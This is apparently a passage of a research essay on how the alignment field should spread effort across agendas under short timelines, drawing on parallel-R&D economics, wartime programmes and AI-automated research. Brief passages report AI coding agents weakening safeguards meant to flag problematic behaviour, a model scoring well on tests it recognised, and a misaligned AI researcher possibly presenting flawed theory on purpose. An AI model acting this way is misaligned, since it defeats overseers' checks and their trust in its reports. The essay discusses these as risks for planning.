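The search-theory rule divides a fixed amount of effort, so extra people for one agenda have to come from another. If the field can also add people and money, a short horizon can be a reason to work on more agendas at once. For example, a field with ten years left could try ten agendas for a year each and stop as soon as one worked, but with only one year left it would have to start all ten now to try them all.

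Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analyses this choice for problems with many possible solutions, none of them likely to work. One of his examples is Thomas Edison, who is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. Scherer, an economist, starts from five assumptions:

- Every approach has the same probability *p* of success.
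- Whether one approach succeeds has no bearing on the others.
- One success is enough, and further successes add nothing.
- Every approach costs the same.
- Every approach takes exactly one period.

The chance that at least one of *N* approaches succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For ten approaches with a 0.2 chance each, that is 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. A field that runs all ten at once reaches 0.89 after one period, while a field that runs them one after another needs ten periods. The table also includes two schedules between these extremes. The average time is measured until an approach works or the last one fails.

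| Schedule | Average number of approaches paid for | Average time in periods | Chance of success within two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Two groups of five | 6.6 | 1.3 | 0.89 |
| Five groups of two | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.36 |

Working faster means trying more approaches, because a field that runs everything at once includes approaches that an earlier success would have made unnecessary. Each further gain in speed also requires more extra approaches than the last. Moving from single attempts to pairs adds about a quarter of an approach for every period saved. Moving from pairs to groups of five adds about 1.5 approaches per period saved, and moving from groups of five to all ten at once adds about ten.

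Whether speed is worth that cost depends on the benefit of success. Adding another approach is worthwhile if that benefit, multiplied by the chance that the new approach succeeds and all the others fail, exceeds the cost of the approach. If each approach has a 0.2 chance of success, a benefit worth 10 times the cost of one approach justifies running four at once, a benefit worth 100 times the cost justifies 14, and a benefit worth 1,000 times the cost justifies 24. So if aligning transformative AI is worth thousands of times the cost of an agenda, it makes sense to run many agendas at once, provided the field can staff them.

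Scherer also considers benefits that accrue every year after a success. The larger these benefits are, the more is lost with each year of delay, which is another reason to run approaches side by side. This applies only to research that produces benefits along the way. If only the final result matters, a field that knew its deadline could use all the time before it.

In that case the cheapest plan starts small and expands, because an early success could make the later attempts unnecessary. For 60 approaches, each with a 0.05 chance of success, spread over six periods, Scherer's best schedule is to try 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. But this costs only 3.3 percent less than trying ten in every period. When nobody knows the deadline, that is a small saving in return for the risk that transformative AI arrives before the largest groups have started.

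Working in sequence also lets researchers learn from failures. Suppose that lessons from a first group of five approaches raise each approach's chance of success in a second group of five from 0.2 to 0.3. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.94, compared with 0.89 if all ten are tried at once. A field with time for two rounds should probably use both. In simulations that Scherer published in 2011, spreading the attempts over two periods instead of one helped substantially, while a third or fourth period added little.

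All of this assumes that the field can add teams. If it has two teams and time for two rounds, it can try four approaches, which gives it a 0.59 chance of success. A shorter deadline would only reduce the number it could try.

### Testing several designs before developing one

The field can avoid relying on a single agenda without running ten full programmes. The economist Richard Nelson studied the choice between pursuing one approach and pursuing several for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft.

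A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then reveal whether the design is a good one, which has a probability of 0.4. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops only one design, and it picks a good one if it has found any. With Nelson's figures, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Chance of finishing within 40 months |
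|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | 0.40 |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | 0.64 |
| Three prototypes at once | $91 million | 46.5 months | 0.78 |
| Up to three prototypes in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | 0.40 |

Building two prototypes costs less on average than building one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 0.40 to 0.64. This saves an average of $12 million in development, more than the $10 million the second prototype adds.

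Scherer points out that Nelson left out the sequence, in which the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is poor too. It is the cheapest and slowest plan in the table. Building two prototypes at once is better value if a month of delay costs more than about $0.5 million. If the aircraft has to be ready within 40 months, the sequence is no more likely than a single prototype to meet the deadline, because any later prototype would finish too late.

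The Air Force example counters the case for concentrating but also partly supports it, because the Air Force tests several designs while testing is cheap and then puts all its development money into one. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommends parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, there is considerable doubt about which option is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment research seems to meet the first two conditions. The two-week trials at Google DeepMind are also cheap, although they can't test everything that matters.

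RAND's case studies give a reason to distrust early favourites. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) draws on about fifty of them, mostly of military projects. In a comparison of six fighter aircraft, four ended up with different engines from those planned, and five needed extensive airframe changes. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role.

But Klein also explains when testing several options is pointless. If developers can improve their estimates only by completing a project, they may as well choose based on their first estimates. If a little early work would improve the estimates, they should do that work before choosing.

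Alignment research falls between these cases, because short trials reveal little about whether a method will work on much stronger models. When the leading agendas differ mainly in how well they would work on those models, prototypes won't show which is best, and the field may have to develop more than one fully.

### When approaches fail together

Developing several agendas helps much less if one flaw could make them all fail. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of such a flaw, and each approach has a 0.2 chance of success overall. Each approach must then have a 0.4 chance of success when the flaw is absent. The chance that at least one of ten approaches succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 0.50, compared with 0.89 if their failures were independent.

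| Number of approaches | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

With the shared flaw, most of the benefit comes from the first five approaches. A sixth of the same kind would raise the chance of success by less than 0.02. An approach without the flaw would raise it by about 0.05, more than three times as much, even if its own chance of success were only 0.1, half that of the others. A ranking that scores each agenda separately wouldn't show this difference.

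Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques and ask which conditions could make each of them fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback: from people, from another AI that follows written principles, or from a supervisor weaker than the model itself (weak-to-strong training). Representation engineering instead finds and changes the internal signals that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The table gives their verdicts on these four techniques and debate:

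| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong training | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds up |
| Models start deceiving their developers early in training | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds up | may fail |
| AI systems collude | holds up | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds up |
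| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds up |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds up |
| Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

The three feedback techniques share five of these six weaknesses, so a field that pursued all three would have far fewer than three independent chances to succeed. Debate and representation engineering share only one. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

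The last weakness affects all of the seven techniques except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt companies not to use it. Building it would also require a different training method and a good deal of new research. An agenda that avoids the common assumptions may therefore be among the hardest to finish in time.

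Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies more on argument than on experiments. It is more useful for finding overlaps than for estimating how often techniques would fail together.

Scherer's assumption that one success is enough also may not hold for alignment. The Air Force can fly a prototype to see whether it works. If ten alignment methods all look good on today's models but only one would work on transformative AI, developers may not know which one to use. They could layer several methods on the same system, as Hobbhahn proposes. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent protections, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, would all fail only once in 10 billion cases. If the ten always failed together, the chance would still be 0.1.

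Such layering requires compatible methods. Dung and Mai think the three feedback techniques and representation engineering combine easily with each other and with current training. Debate may be harder to add, because it assumes that a model acquires its abilities and alignment in the same process.

Shared assumptions can also mislead people about how safe a system is. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they could all be misleading.

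Scherer observed that approaches within one organisation tend to stay within the narrow range its leading professionals favour. Ten teams at one AI company may therefore offer less protection than fewer teams spread across organisations with different views.

### How the atomic bomb programme used parallel approaches

The best-known parallel programme is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its managers needed a material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction and a bomb design that would set the reaction off. One candidate was uranium 235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, which was easier to separate chemically but about which almost nothing was known. Because the two materials posed such different difficulties, plutonium was a good backup for uranium.

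The US authorities initially supported five routes to these materials. In May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million, according to Scherer. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes a letter from that spring by James Conant, one of the programme's leaders. Conant thought all five looked equally promising, but he expected unforeseen delays to slow some by six months or a year, so dropping some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

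Scherer notes that the routes to fissile material changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the leaders were gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by passing it as a gas through barriers, and centrifuges, which separate it by spinning. The centrifuges proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities cancelled the production plant in November 1942. A programme that had backed only centrifuges would have lost nearly a year. Electromagnetic separation, which was not one of the two leaders in 1941, became the most promising way to enrich uranium and later helped supply the Hiroshima bomb.

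The programme also pursued two main bomb designs. In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of material into another. In the implosion design, explosives crush a core from all sides. The Los Alamos laboratory gave priority to the gun design and kept a small group working on implosion as a backup.

In April 1944, tests on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that it split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the Manhattan Project's leaders had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work, and they had no other usable design for plutonium. The gun design was still usable with uranium, but none of the uranium plants was producing sufficiently enriched material.

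Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. The programme tested that design successfully in July 1945 and used it in the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used the gun design with uranium.

The uranium routes were more useful together than as rivals. In 1944 the leaders revived thermal diffusion, which they had dropped at the beginning. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but its output could feed the gaseous diffusion plant, which fed the electromagnetic one. Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel research missed this possibility because they assumed that managers eventually pick one path. The plants were easy to combine because they all produced uranium at some level of enrichment, whereas alignment methods are much less interchangeable.

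Lenfle also thinks urgency was the main reason for working in parallel. With more time, the managers would probably have done more basic research before developing anything. This supports Scherer's argument that a deadline can call for more approaches at once. It doesn't support giving every approach equal resources, since the small group working on implosion was enough to keep that option open.

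### A recent case and the limits of famous successes

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's effort to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines, is a more recent example. A vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer to develop. By mid-October 2020, the programme had committed more than $10 billion to six candidates, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

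GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the programme chose vaccines that stimulate the immune system in different ways, which reduced the risk that all of them would fail if one technology did. By 30 January 2021, five of the six candidates had entered large final-stage trials and regulators had authorised two for emergency use. By August 2021, according to GAO, they had authorised three.

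With hindsight, picking one of the six at random would have given a 50 percent chance of choosing a vaccine that regulators had authorised by then. Picking two would have given an 80 percent chance of at least one success, and picking three a 95 percent chance. The programme needed several candidates to be reasonably sure of a vaccine, but probably not dozens.

The number of candidates doesn't explain all the speed. Companies also overlapped or combined stages of their trials and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials finished. These steps would have saved time even with a single candidate.

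The atomic bomb and vaccine programmes are well known because they worked, so they can't show how often parallel programmes succeed. Scherer says there is no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel paths, though he believes the best-known cases are not unusual. Even if he is right, a common strategy may still fail often, and people rarely write about programmes in which every path failed.

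Both programmes also had a reliable final test, which alignment research lacks. The physicists could explode a bomb in the desert, and the vaccine makers could compare vaccinated volunteers with unvaccinated ones.

### Whether money can buy more alignment research

The Manhattan Project had almost unlimited resources, including the help of several Nobel laureates and many of the largest companies in the United States. In alignment research, by contrast, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck and that there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. More money can't quickly increase the number of experienced researchers, because that experience takes years to gain.

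AI models can now do some alignment research cheaply. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of an AI model the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI copies reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the copies' best ideas on a large Anthropic model with the company's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

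*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this work to ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for human researchers. The best AI-designed methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests that the AI researchers had never seen. They also beat the best human idea on the seven problems for which people submitted ideas. That comparison favours the AI researchers, because the people had at most eight hours and could not refine their ideas after seeing results.

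Running many attempts does not guarantee that they will differ. In work on sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods that the AI researchers proposed used the same basic technique. Wen and colleagues found that their AI researchers made faster progress when each started from a different direction. Chen and colleagues, however, found no benefit from giving theirs different directions suggested by people, and no link between the variety of ideas and the results.

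Repetition may do little harm when a score quickly shows whether a method works. It is more worrying when no good score exists, such as when someone must judge whether a result will carry over to a much stronger model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and that AI trained on it will make mistakes that people are likely to miss. Copies of one model also share training, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of different people, and a thousand copies could run many more experiments without giving the field many more independent chances of success.

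The number of agendas the field can pursue at once may therefore depend on how many experienced people each one still needs. Suppose the field has 20 people who can lead such work and each agenda needs four of them. The field can then run five agendas, however many AI researchers it can afford. If AI took over enough of the measurable work to reduce that need to two, the same 20 people could run ten.

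## Deciding about research that cannot finish in time

Extra people and cheap AI researchers help most when an agenda divides into separate experiments. They help much less with serial research, where steps must follow one another. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, is a common example of an agenda that might take people decades to finish without AI help. According to a summary in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, an online discussion from March 2026, the field tries to define ideas such as agency, decision-making and abstraction precisely, in the hope that this will help align AI far more capable than people.

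In the earlier example, with 2, 6 or 20 years left, an eight-year agenda had to be 3.3 times as valuable as a quick one. A 25-year agenda would miss the deadline in all three cases, so no advantage in value could make up for its slowness. Anyone who still wants to work on it has to expect a later deadline or think that unfinished work is worth something.

### Why some research is hard to hurry

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares serial research to building a skyscraper, where each storey needs the one below it. If avoiding a risk takes a lot of deep and novel research, it may be worth starting early, because assigning many people at once later would bring diminishing returns. But Ord was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay. The examples he knew from business had a time scale of a couple of years at most.

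In 2022, an alignment researcher proposed a toy model with much longer steps. In this model, aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AI were 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal because only 24 years would remain, even if the field got all 900 of the other person-years in exchange.

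The numbers are invented, but the researcher expected long steps because technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts. A later generation then learns enough to see the problem while still young enough to find a new approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however many people join. The same researcher's rule of thumb is that work close to observing how today's models behave is easy to divide among people, unlike work that depends on finding the right concepts.

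One reader objected that all the examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers have often worked much faster in wartime. The researcher replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers could help once somebody had worked out what to build. Another reader thought the argument held only if success requires a complete theory. If less rigorous methods are enough to align models of roughly human ability, those models could help develop methods for the next ones. Hobbhahn's minimum plan relies on a similar idea, since it aims first for a trustworthy AI that can speed up alignment research.

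Serial work can be a reason to start an agenda immediately or to drop it, depending on the deadline. Suppose one agenda needs 18 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people, and another needs 18 years of work done in sequence. If there are 20 years left, the field could put off the first agenda for 18 years and then have nine people finish it in two, but it would have to start the second within two years. An agenda with 25 years of serial work couldn't finish even if it started today, so someone who only values a finished method should drop it. If the longest plausible timeline were 27 years instead of 20, that agenda would be one of the most urgent to start.

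Starting early also has a drawback, which Ord calls nearsightedness. People working long before a danger arrives know less about which problem matters and have worse tools. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. But course setting, which means checking whether effort is going in the right direction and redirecting it if not, is more valuable early because all later work benefits.

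Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. With only a few years left, there is less to gain by waiting for better information, but a change of course also has less time to produce results. The short time matters less if AI systems do an enormous amount of research in those few years.

### Leaving the work for AI to finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov argues that long-horizon research keeps its value even if timelines are short, because he expects AI systems to take over part of alignment research before the most dangerous systems arrive. People will direct these systems better if they already understand the possible lines of research. An agenda with clear questions and some partial results can serve as useful instructions, while a vague one gives an AI little to work with. If nobody has prepared such agendas, people will have to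 rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

Partial progress is therefore valuable even if no human finishes the agenda. This argument does not depend on timelines possibly being long. Nesov applies it particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, because control and language model interpretability are already more likely to be useful soon.

The value of such a head start can be written as

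*h* × *a* × *g*,

where *h* is the probability that AI can do this kind of research well while there is still time to use the results, *a* is the probability that somebody then sets it to work on the agenda, and *g* is how much the human groundwork raises the chance of getting a usable method. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.10, the product is 0.02, or two percentage points. That is small, but an agenda that counted only if humans finished it would score zero.

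*g* depends on how much difference the groundwork makes. If AI systems would have reached the same point by themselves in an afternoon, *g* is close to zero, however good the human work was. One reader compared this with ageing research, much of which involves collecting data about very slow processes. Future AI can't collect ten years of past measurements that nobody took. Agent foundations involves little waiting of this kind, so any head start from earlier work has to come from better questions and concepts.

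The speed of AI researchers matters as well as their number. In an article for Epoch AI, a research organisation, the writer doubts that doubling the number of researchers will always speed up progress by the same proportion. A thousand copies of an AI would not shorten a serial step. An AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months. But if one of those years were spent waiting for experiments that could not be sped up, the work would take about a year and a half. Theory is the slowest kind of research for humans but could be among the fastest for AI, provided the AI is good at it.

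### Objections to relying on a handover

Several people who replied to Nesov doubted that anyone would pass the work on. One pointed out that an AI workforce will pursue an agenda only if the people directing it, or the AI systems they defer to, choose it. If so, theorists should prioritize making their agenda credible to AI companies, or all their work may be wasted. If *a* fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in the example, the head start would be worth half a percentage point instead of two.

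Another reader thought company leaders would matter little, because at least one company would sell access to a model close to the best, and outside researchers could use it for whatever they liked. Others replied that companies control far more computing power and might keep their strongest models to themselves, for example because of the risk of cyberattacks. A 90-day lead might also become a very large difference in ability if progress accelerated.

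Some evidence supports that worry. OpenAI used an internal model for the mathematical results it published in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But not every agenda needs the strongest model or much computing power, and a small theory group might manage with the public version.

One critic argued that deep theory also takes time from testing current systems or improving policy, and guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. This guess is close to the penalty that Kokotajlo's forecast implied for a five-year project, and it still leaves theory with some value. In the example, a team that could add three percentage points through near-term work should do that, while a team that could add only one should stay with the theory. People trained in mathematics may well be in the second position.

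The same critic worried that a wrong start could mislead AI researchers and entrench bad ideas. Suppose sound groundwork adds 0.15 to the chance of a usable method, and misleading groundwork subtracts 0.05. If the groundwork has a 75 percent chance of being sound, it adds 0.10 on average, the value of *g* used above, but if that chance is only 25 percent, it adds nothing on average. The critic suggested leaving AI researchers less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. A record of why earlier ideas failed might also reduce the danger, since writing one doesn't require claiming that the current direction is correct.

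Researchers who already work on theory have an obvious motive to believe it is still worth doing, as the critic also noted. One test for this bias is whether they have changed what they do. Someone preparing work for AI would put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easier, and might look for a role supervising AI researchers. Another reader concluded that the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. Someone who carries on with the same 25-year programme may be using the argument as an excuse.

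The most serious objection is that the AI doing the research might not be trustworthy. One participant said it would be misaligned. Such a system might produce a flawed theory of alignment, by accident or on purpose, and present it convincingly. Others disagreed about whether AI able to do this research would have goals of its own, and one pointed out that the systems of the time did not act very independently. By late 2026, companies were running AI agents on long tasks with much less supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an incident in which two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

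This objection implies that slow agendas depend on quick ones. For example, progress on control raises *h* because people could then use an AI they don't fully trust. If everyone worked on theory, there might be no AI that people could safely ask to finish it. The handover argument therefore supports doing some long-horizon research alongside near-term work, but not replacing one with the other.

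### What AI could take over in late 2026

AI labour was already a large part of AI research by then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes gives the main figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
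| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from agents becoming more capable. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing code for running and serving models.

Those tasks take hours, while a serial step in a theoretical agenda may take years and begin without a clear task. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement in interviews. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work its researchers handed off, and that people still set the priorities. A participant in the March discussion of agent foundations found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code,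 had "mediocre taste" but was good at quick, simple tests.

People may not remain better than AI at research judgement for long. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and its interviewees credited them to people, but they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence of keeping an advantage over AI in coming up with ideas. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

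Mathematics shows how much AI can do when a machine can check the result. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after confirming four things:

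- The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs written in different programming languages.

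The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected the result. Nobody had to trust Claude or understand the proof first. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a guide for human readers, was 265 pages long two days after the release. It was still a working draft, and it relied on the Lean version for thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

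This removes much of the objection about trust, but only for questions that people can state as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed on what needed proving long before any AI could prove it. In agent foundations, much of the difficulty is finding the right thing to prove. A theorem might establish that any agent meeting certain conditions will let its developers switch it off. A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but not that a trained neural network meets them or that the definition of an agent captures what people are worried about.

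*Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the area, describes the work as neither really mathematics nor really science. Mathematicians can prove theorems from axioms that need not reflect reality, and scientists can test a theory by its predictions. The researcher does neither in quite the usual way, so no standard test would settle whether an AI's contribution was good.

Bowkis and colleagues distrust human judgement on some hard-to-check tasks, including steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions. In most fields, people find such mistakes by trial and error, but that is dangerous when the mistake is wrongly concluding that a powerful AI is safe. Choosing which agenda to give AI researchers is therefore among the hardest decisions for people to check. This is a reason for humans to prepare the options themselves, as Nesov wants, although they may also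 choose wrongly.

Even mathematics is harder to hand over when people have to find the mistakes by reading. The day after OpenAI published its October results, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI had supplied formal versions of many of its proofs, but readers still have to check anything those versions leave out.

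Chen and colleagues' experiments are evidence against Nesov's argument on problems where results can be scored well. Their AI researchers did no better when they started from human ideas, which suggests that *g* is small for problems like reducing sycophancy. But Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Human groundwork probably adds most on those problems, where it is also hardest to tell whether the AI has used it well.

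The best candidates for a handover lie between these extremes. In these agendas, people can use their judgement to turn a vague question into a precise one, and AI can then do years of work on an answer that a machine can check. A researcher with two years left might get further by producing three well-chosen conjectures than by trying to prove one. The conjectures would also be easier for an AI company to assess, and a critic could object to a bad definition before AI researchers built on it.

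### If nothing near-term can work

Another argument for slow research does not depend on AI finishing the work. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* starts from the premise that no available approach can reduce the danger soon. The argument also supports recruiting people, building a research community and doing foundational work, all of which could matter if the catastrophe does not come when expected.

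The premise can be weaker than that, but only slightly when timelines are short. Suppose a long-term project would add 5 percentage points to the chance of success if there is time to finish it, and nothing otherwise. With a 30 percent chance of enough time, it adds 1.5 points on average, so it is better than any near-term project that adds less than that. With a 5 percent chance, it adds only 0.25 points, so near-term work has to be much closer to useless for the long-term project to be better.

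The essay's author does not hold the view, and recommends funding a variety of projects because some approaches could plausibly be ready in the near term. The author also thinks that trying an unpromising near-term project is better than making no attempt to avert a catastrophe. One commenter thought nobody could justify the premise with confidence, because researchers had hardly tried any near-term approaches. Researchers have since tried many more, but tests on today's models cannot show that every near-term approach would add less than a quarter of a percentage point.

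## Setting review dates and keeping the option to switch

Any near-term approach the field backs may turn out not to work. Option value is the value of being able to change course after learning more. It depends on how much time is left when the field learns that the approach doesn't work, and on whether another agenda is far enough along to replace it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has four years and the favoured agenda has a 0.5 chance of working, with failure becoming clear after two years. If everyone works on the favoured agenda and it fails, they have to start another from nothing, with a 0.1 chance of success in the remaining two years. The overall chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55.

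If the field instead gives a fifth of its effort to a backup from the start, the favourite's chance of working falls to 0.46. But the backup now has two years of groundwork and a 0.3 chance of working if the favourite fails. The chance that at least one works is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.3, or about 0.62.

Keeping the option to switch is worthwhile only if researchers find out that the leading agenda is failing while they still have time to move effort to the backup. With only two years left, they find out at the deadline. By then the backup has received only a fifth of the effort and has, say, a 0.05 chance of success. Hedging therefore gives a total chance of 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.05, or about 0.49, compared with 0.50 for full concentration.

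However, hedging gains about 0.07 if four years remain and loses only about 0.01 if two remain. Researchers should therefore keep the backup unless they are more than about 85 percent sure that only two years remain.

In the four-year case, the backup also needs at least a 0.17 chance of success after the favourite has failed. A backup that relies on the same assumptions as the favourite may not reach that, because whatever made the favourite fail will probably make the backup fail too.

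All of this assumes that people notice when the favoured agenda is failing. If a review detects failure only some of the time, the backup often goes unused. With these numbers, hedging is better only if the review catches more than about 36 percent of failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on tests it had learned to recognise illustrates how a review could miss a failure.

### When to stop paying for a backup

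Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, used real projects and a computer simulation to study when a manager should start or continue work on several approaches at once. Putting all effort into one approach, then starting another from scratch if it fails, is an example of what they call a sequential strategy.

They give three reasons for working in parallel: to inform a choice, to keep options open, and to hedge against a bad outcome. These can require very different amounts of work. A small trial may be enough to inform a choice, while a hedge needs a backup that could actually be finished.

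The decision to continue depends on figures that change during the work, so the manager has to keep collecting them. Abernathy and Rosenbloom show that managers can do this in real projects, and suggest that ignoring the figures is costly. A companion paper, *Parallel and sequential R&D strategies* (1968), draws on 14 projects and considers what happens when managers choose with incomplete information.

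In the illustrative case, suppose the favourite gets such good results that its chance of success rises to 0.90 with everyone working on it, or 0.86 with a fifth still on the backup. If the other figures stay the same, the overall chance of success is 0.90 if the field keeps hedging and 0.91 if it concentrates, so it should move the backup's people to the favourite. But that only follows if the results are good evidence about future systems. A good score on today's models might justify raising the favourite's chance only to 0.6, and then the backup would still be worth keeping.

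### Dropping half the agendas at each review

With more than two agendas, a field can start several, drop the weaker half at each review, and double the effort on each of the rest. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced this procedure, called sequential halving, for a player who has a fixed number of trials and only needs to find the best option by the end. Nelson recommended something similar for the Air Force in 1959, cutting the list of competing projects as estimates improved.

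Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, set out the steps and apply the procedure to choosing settings for machine learning programs. If *B* is the total budget and *n* the number of options, there are log₂ *n* rounds (rounded up), and each round gets an equal share of the budget. In a round with *S* options left, each receives

*B* / (*S* × log₂ *n*).

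Take eight agendas and 48 researchers, with a review every year. Eight agendas need three rounds, so the budget is 144 researcher-years:

| Year | Agendas | Researchers on each | Total work on each by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 researcher-years |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 researcher-years |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 42 researcher-years |

After the third review, one agenda is left. It has had 42 researcher-years of work, compared with 18 if the field had divided people equally throughout. The extra work matters for alignment because agendas improve with work, so the procedure develops the eventual winner as well as testing it.

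Three years may be too long. With a review every four months, the field would finish in one year, but at the first review, reviewers would have to judge each agenda on two researcher-years of work.

Nobody knows the budget either, because nobody knows the deadline. Jamieson and Talwalkar handle an unknown budget by running the whole procedure with a small budget, then again with twice as much, and so on, reusing earlier progress. The 48 researchers might spend three months on a first pass, six months on a second and a year on a third. They would have a provisional winner after three months, and an agenda they had wrongly dropped would get another chance in the next pass. But they would lose time by changing agendas so often.

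### How noisy or slow results defeat the procedure

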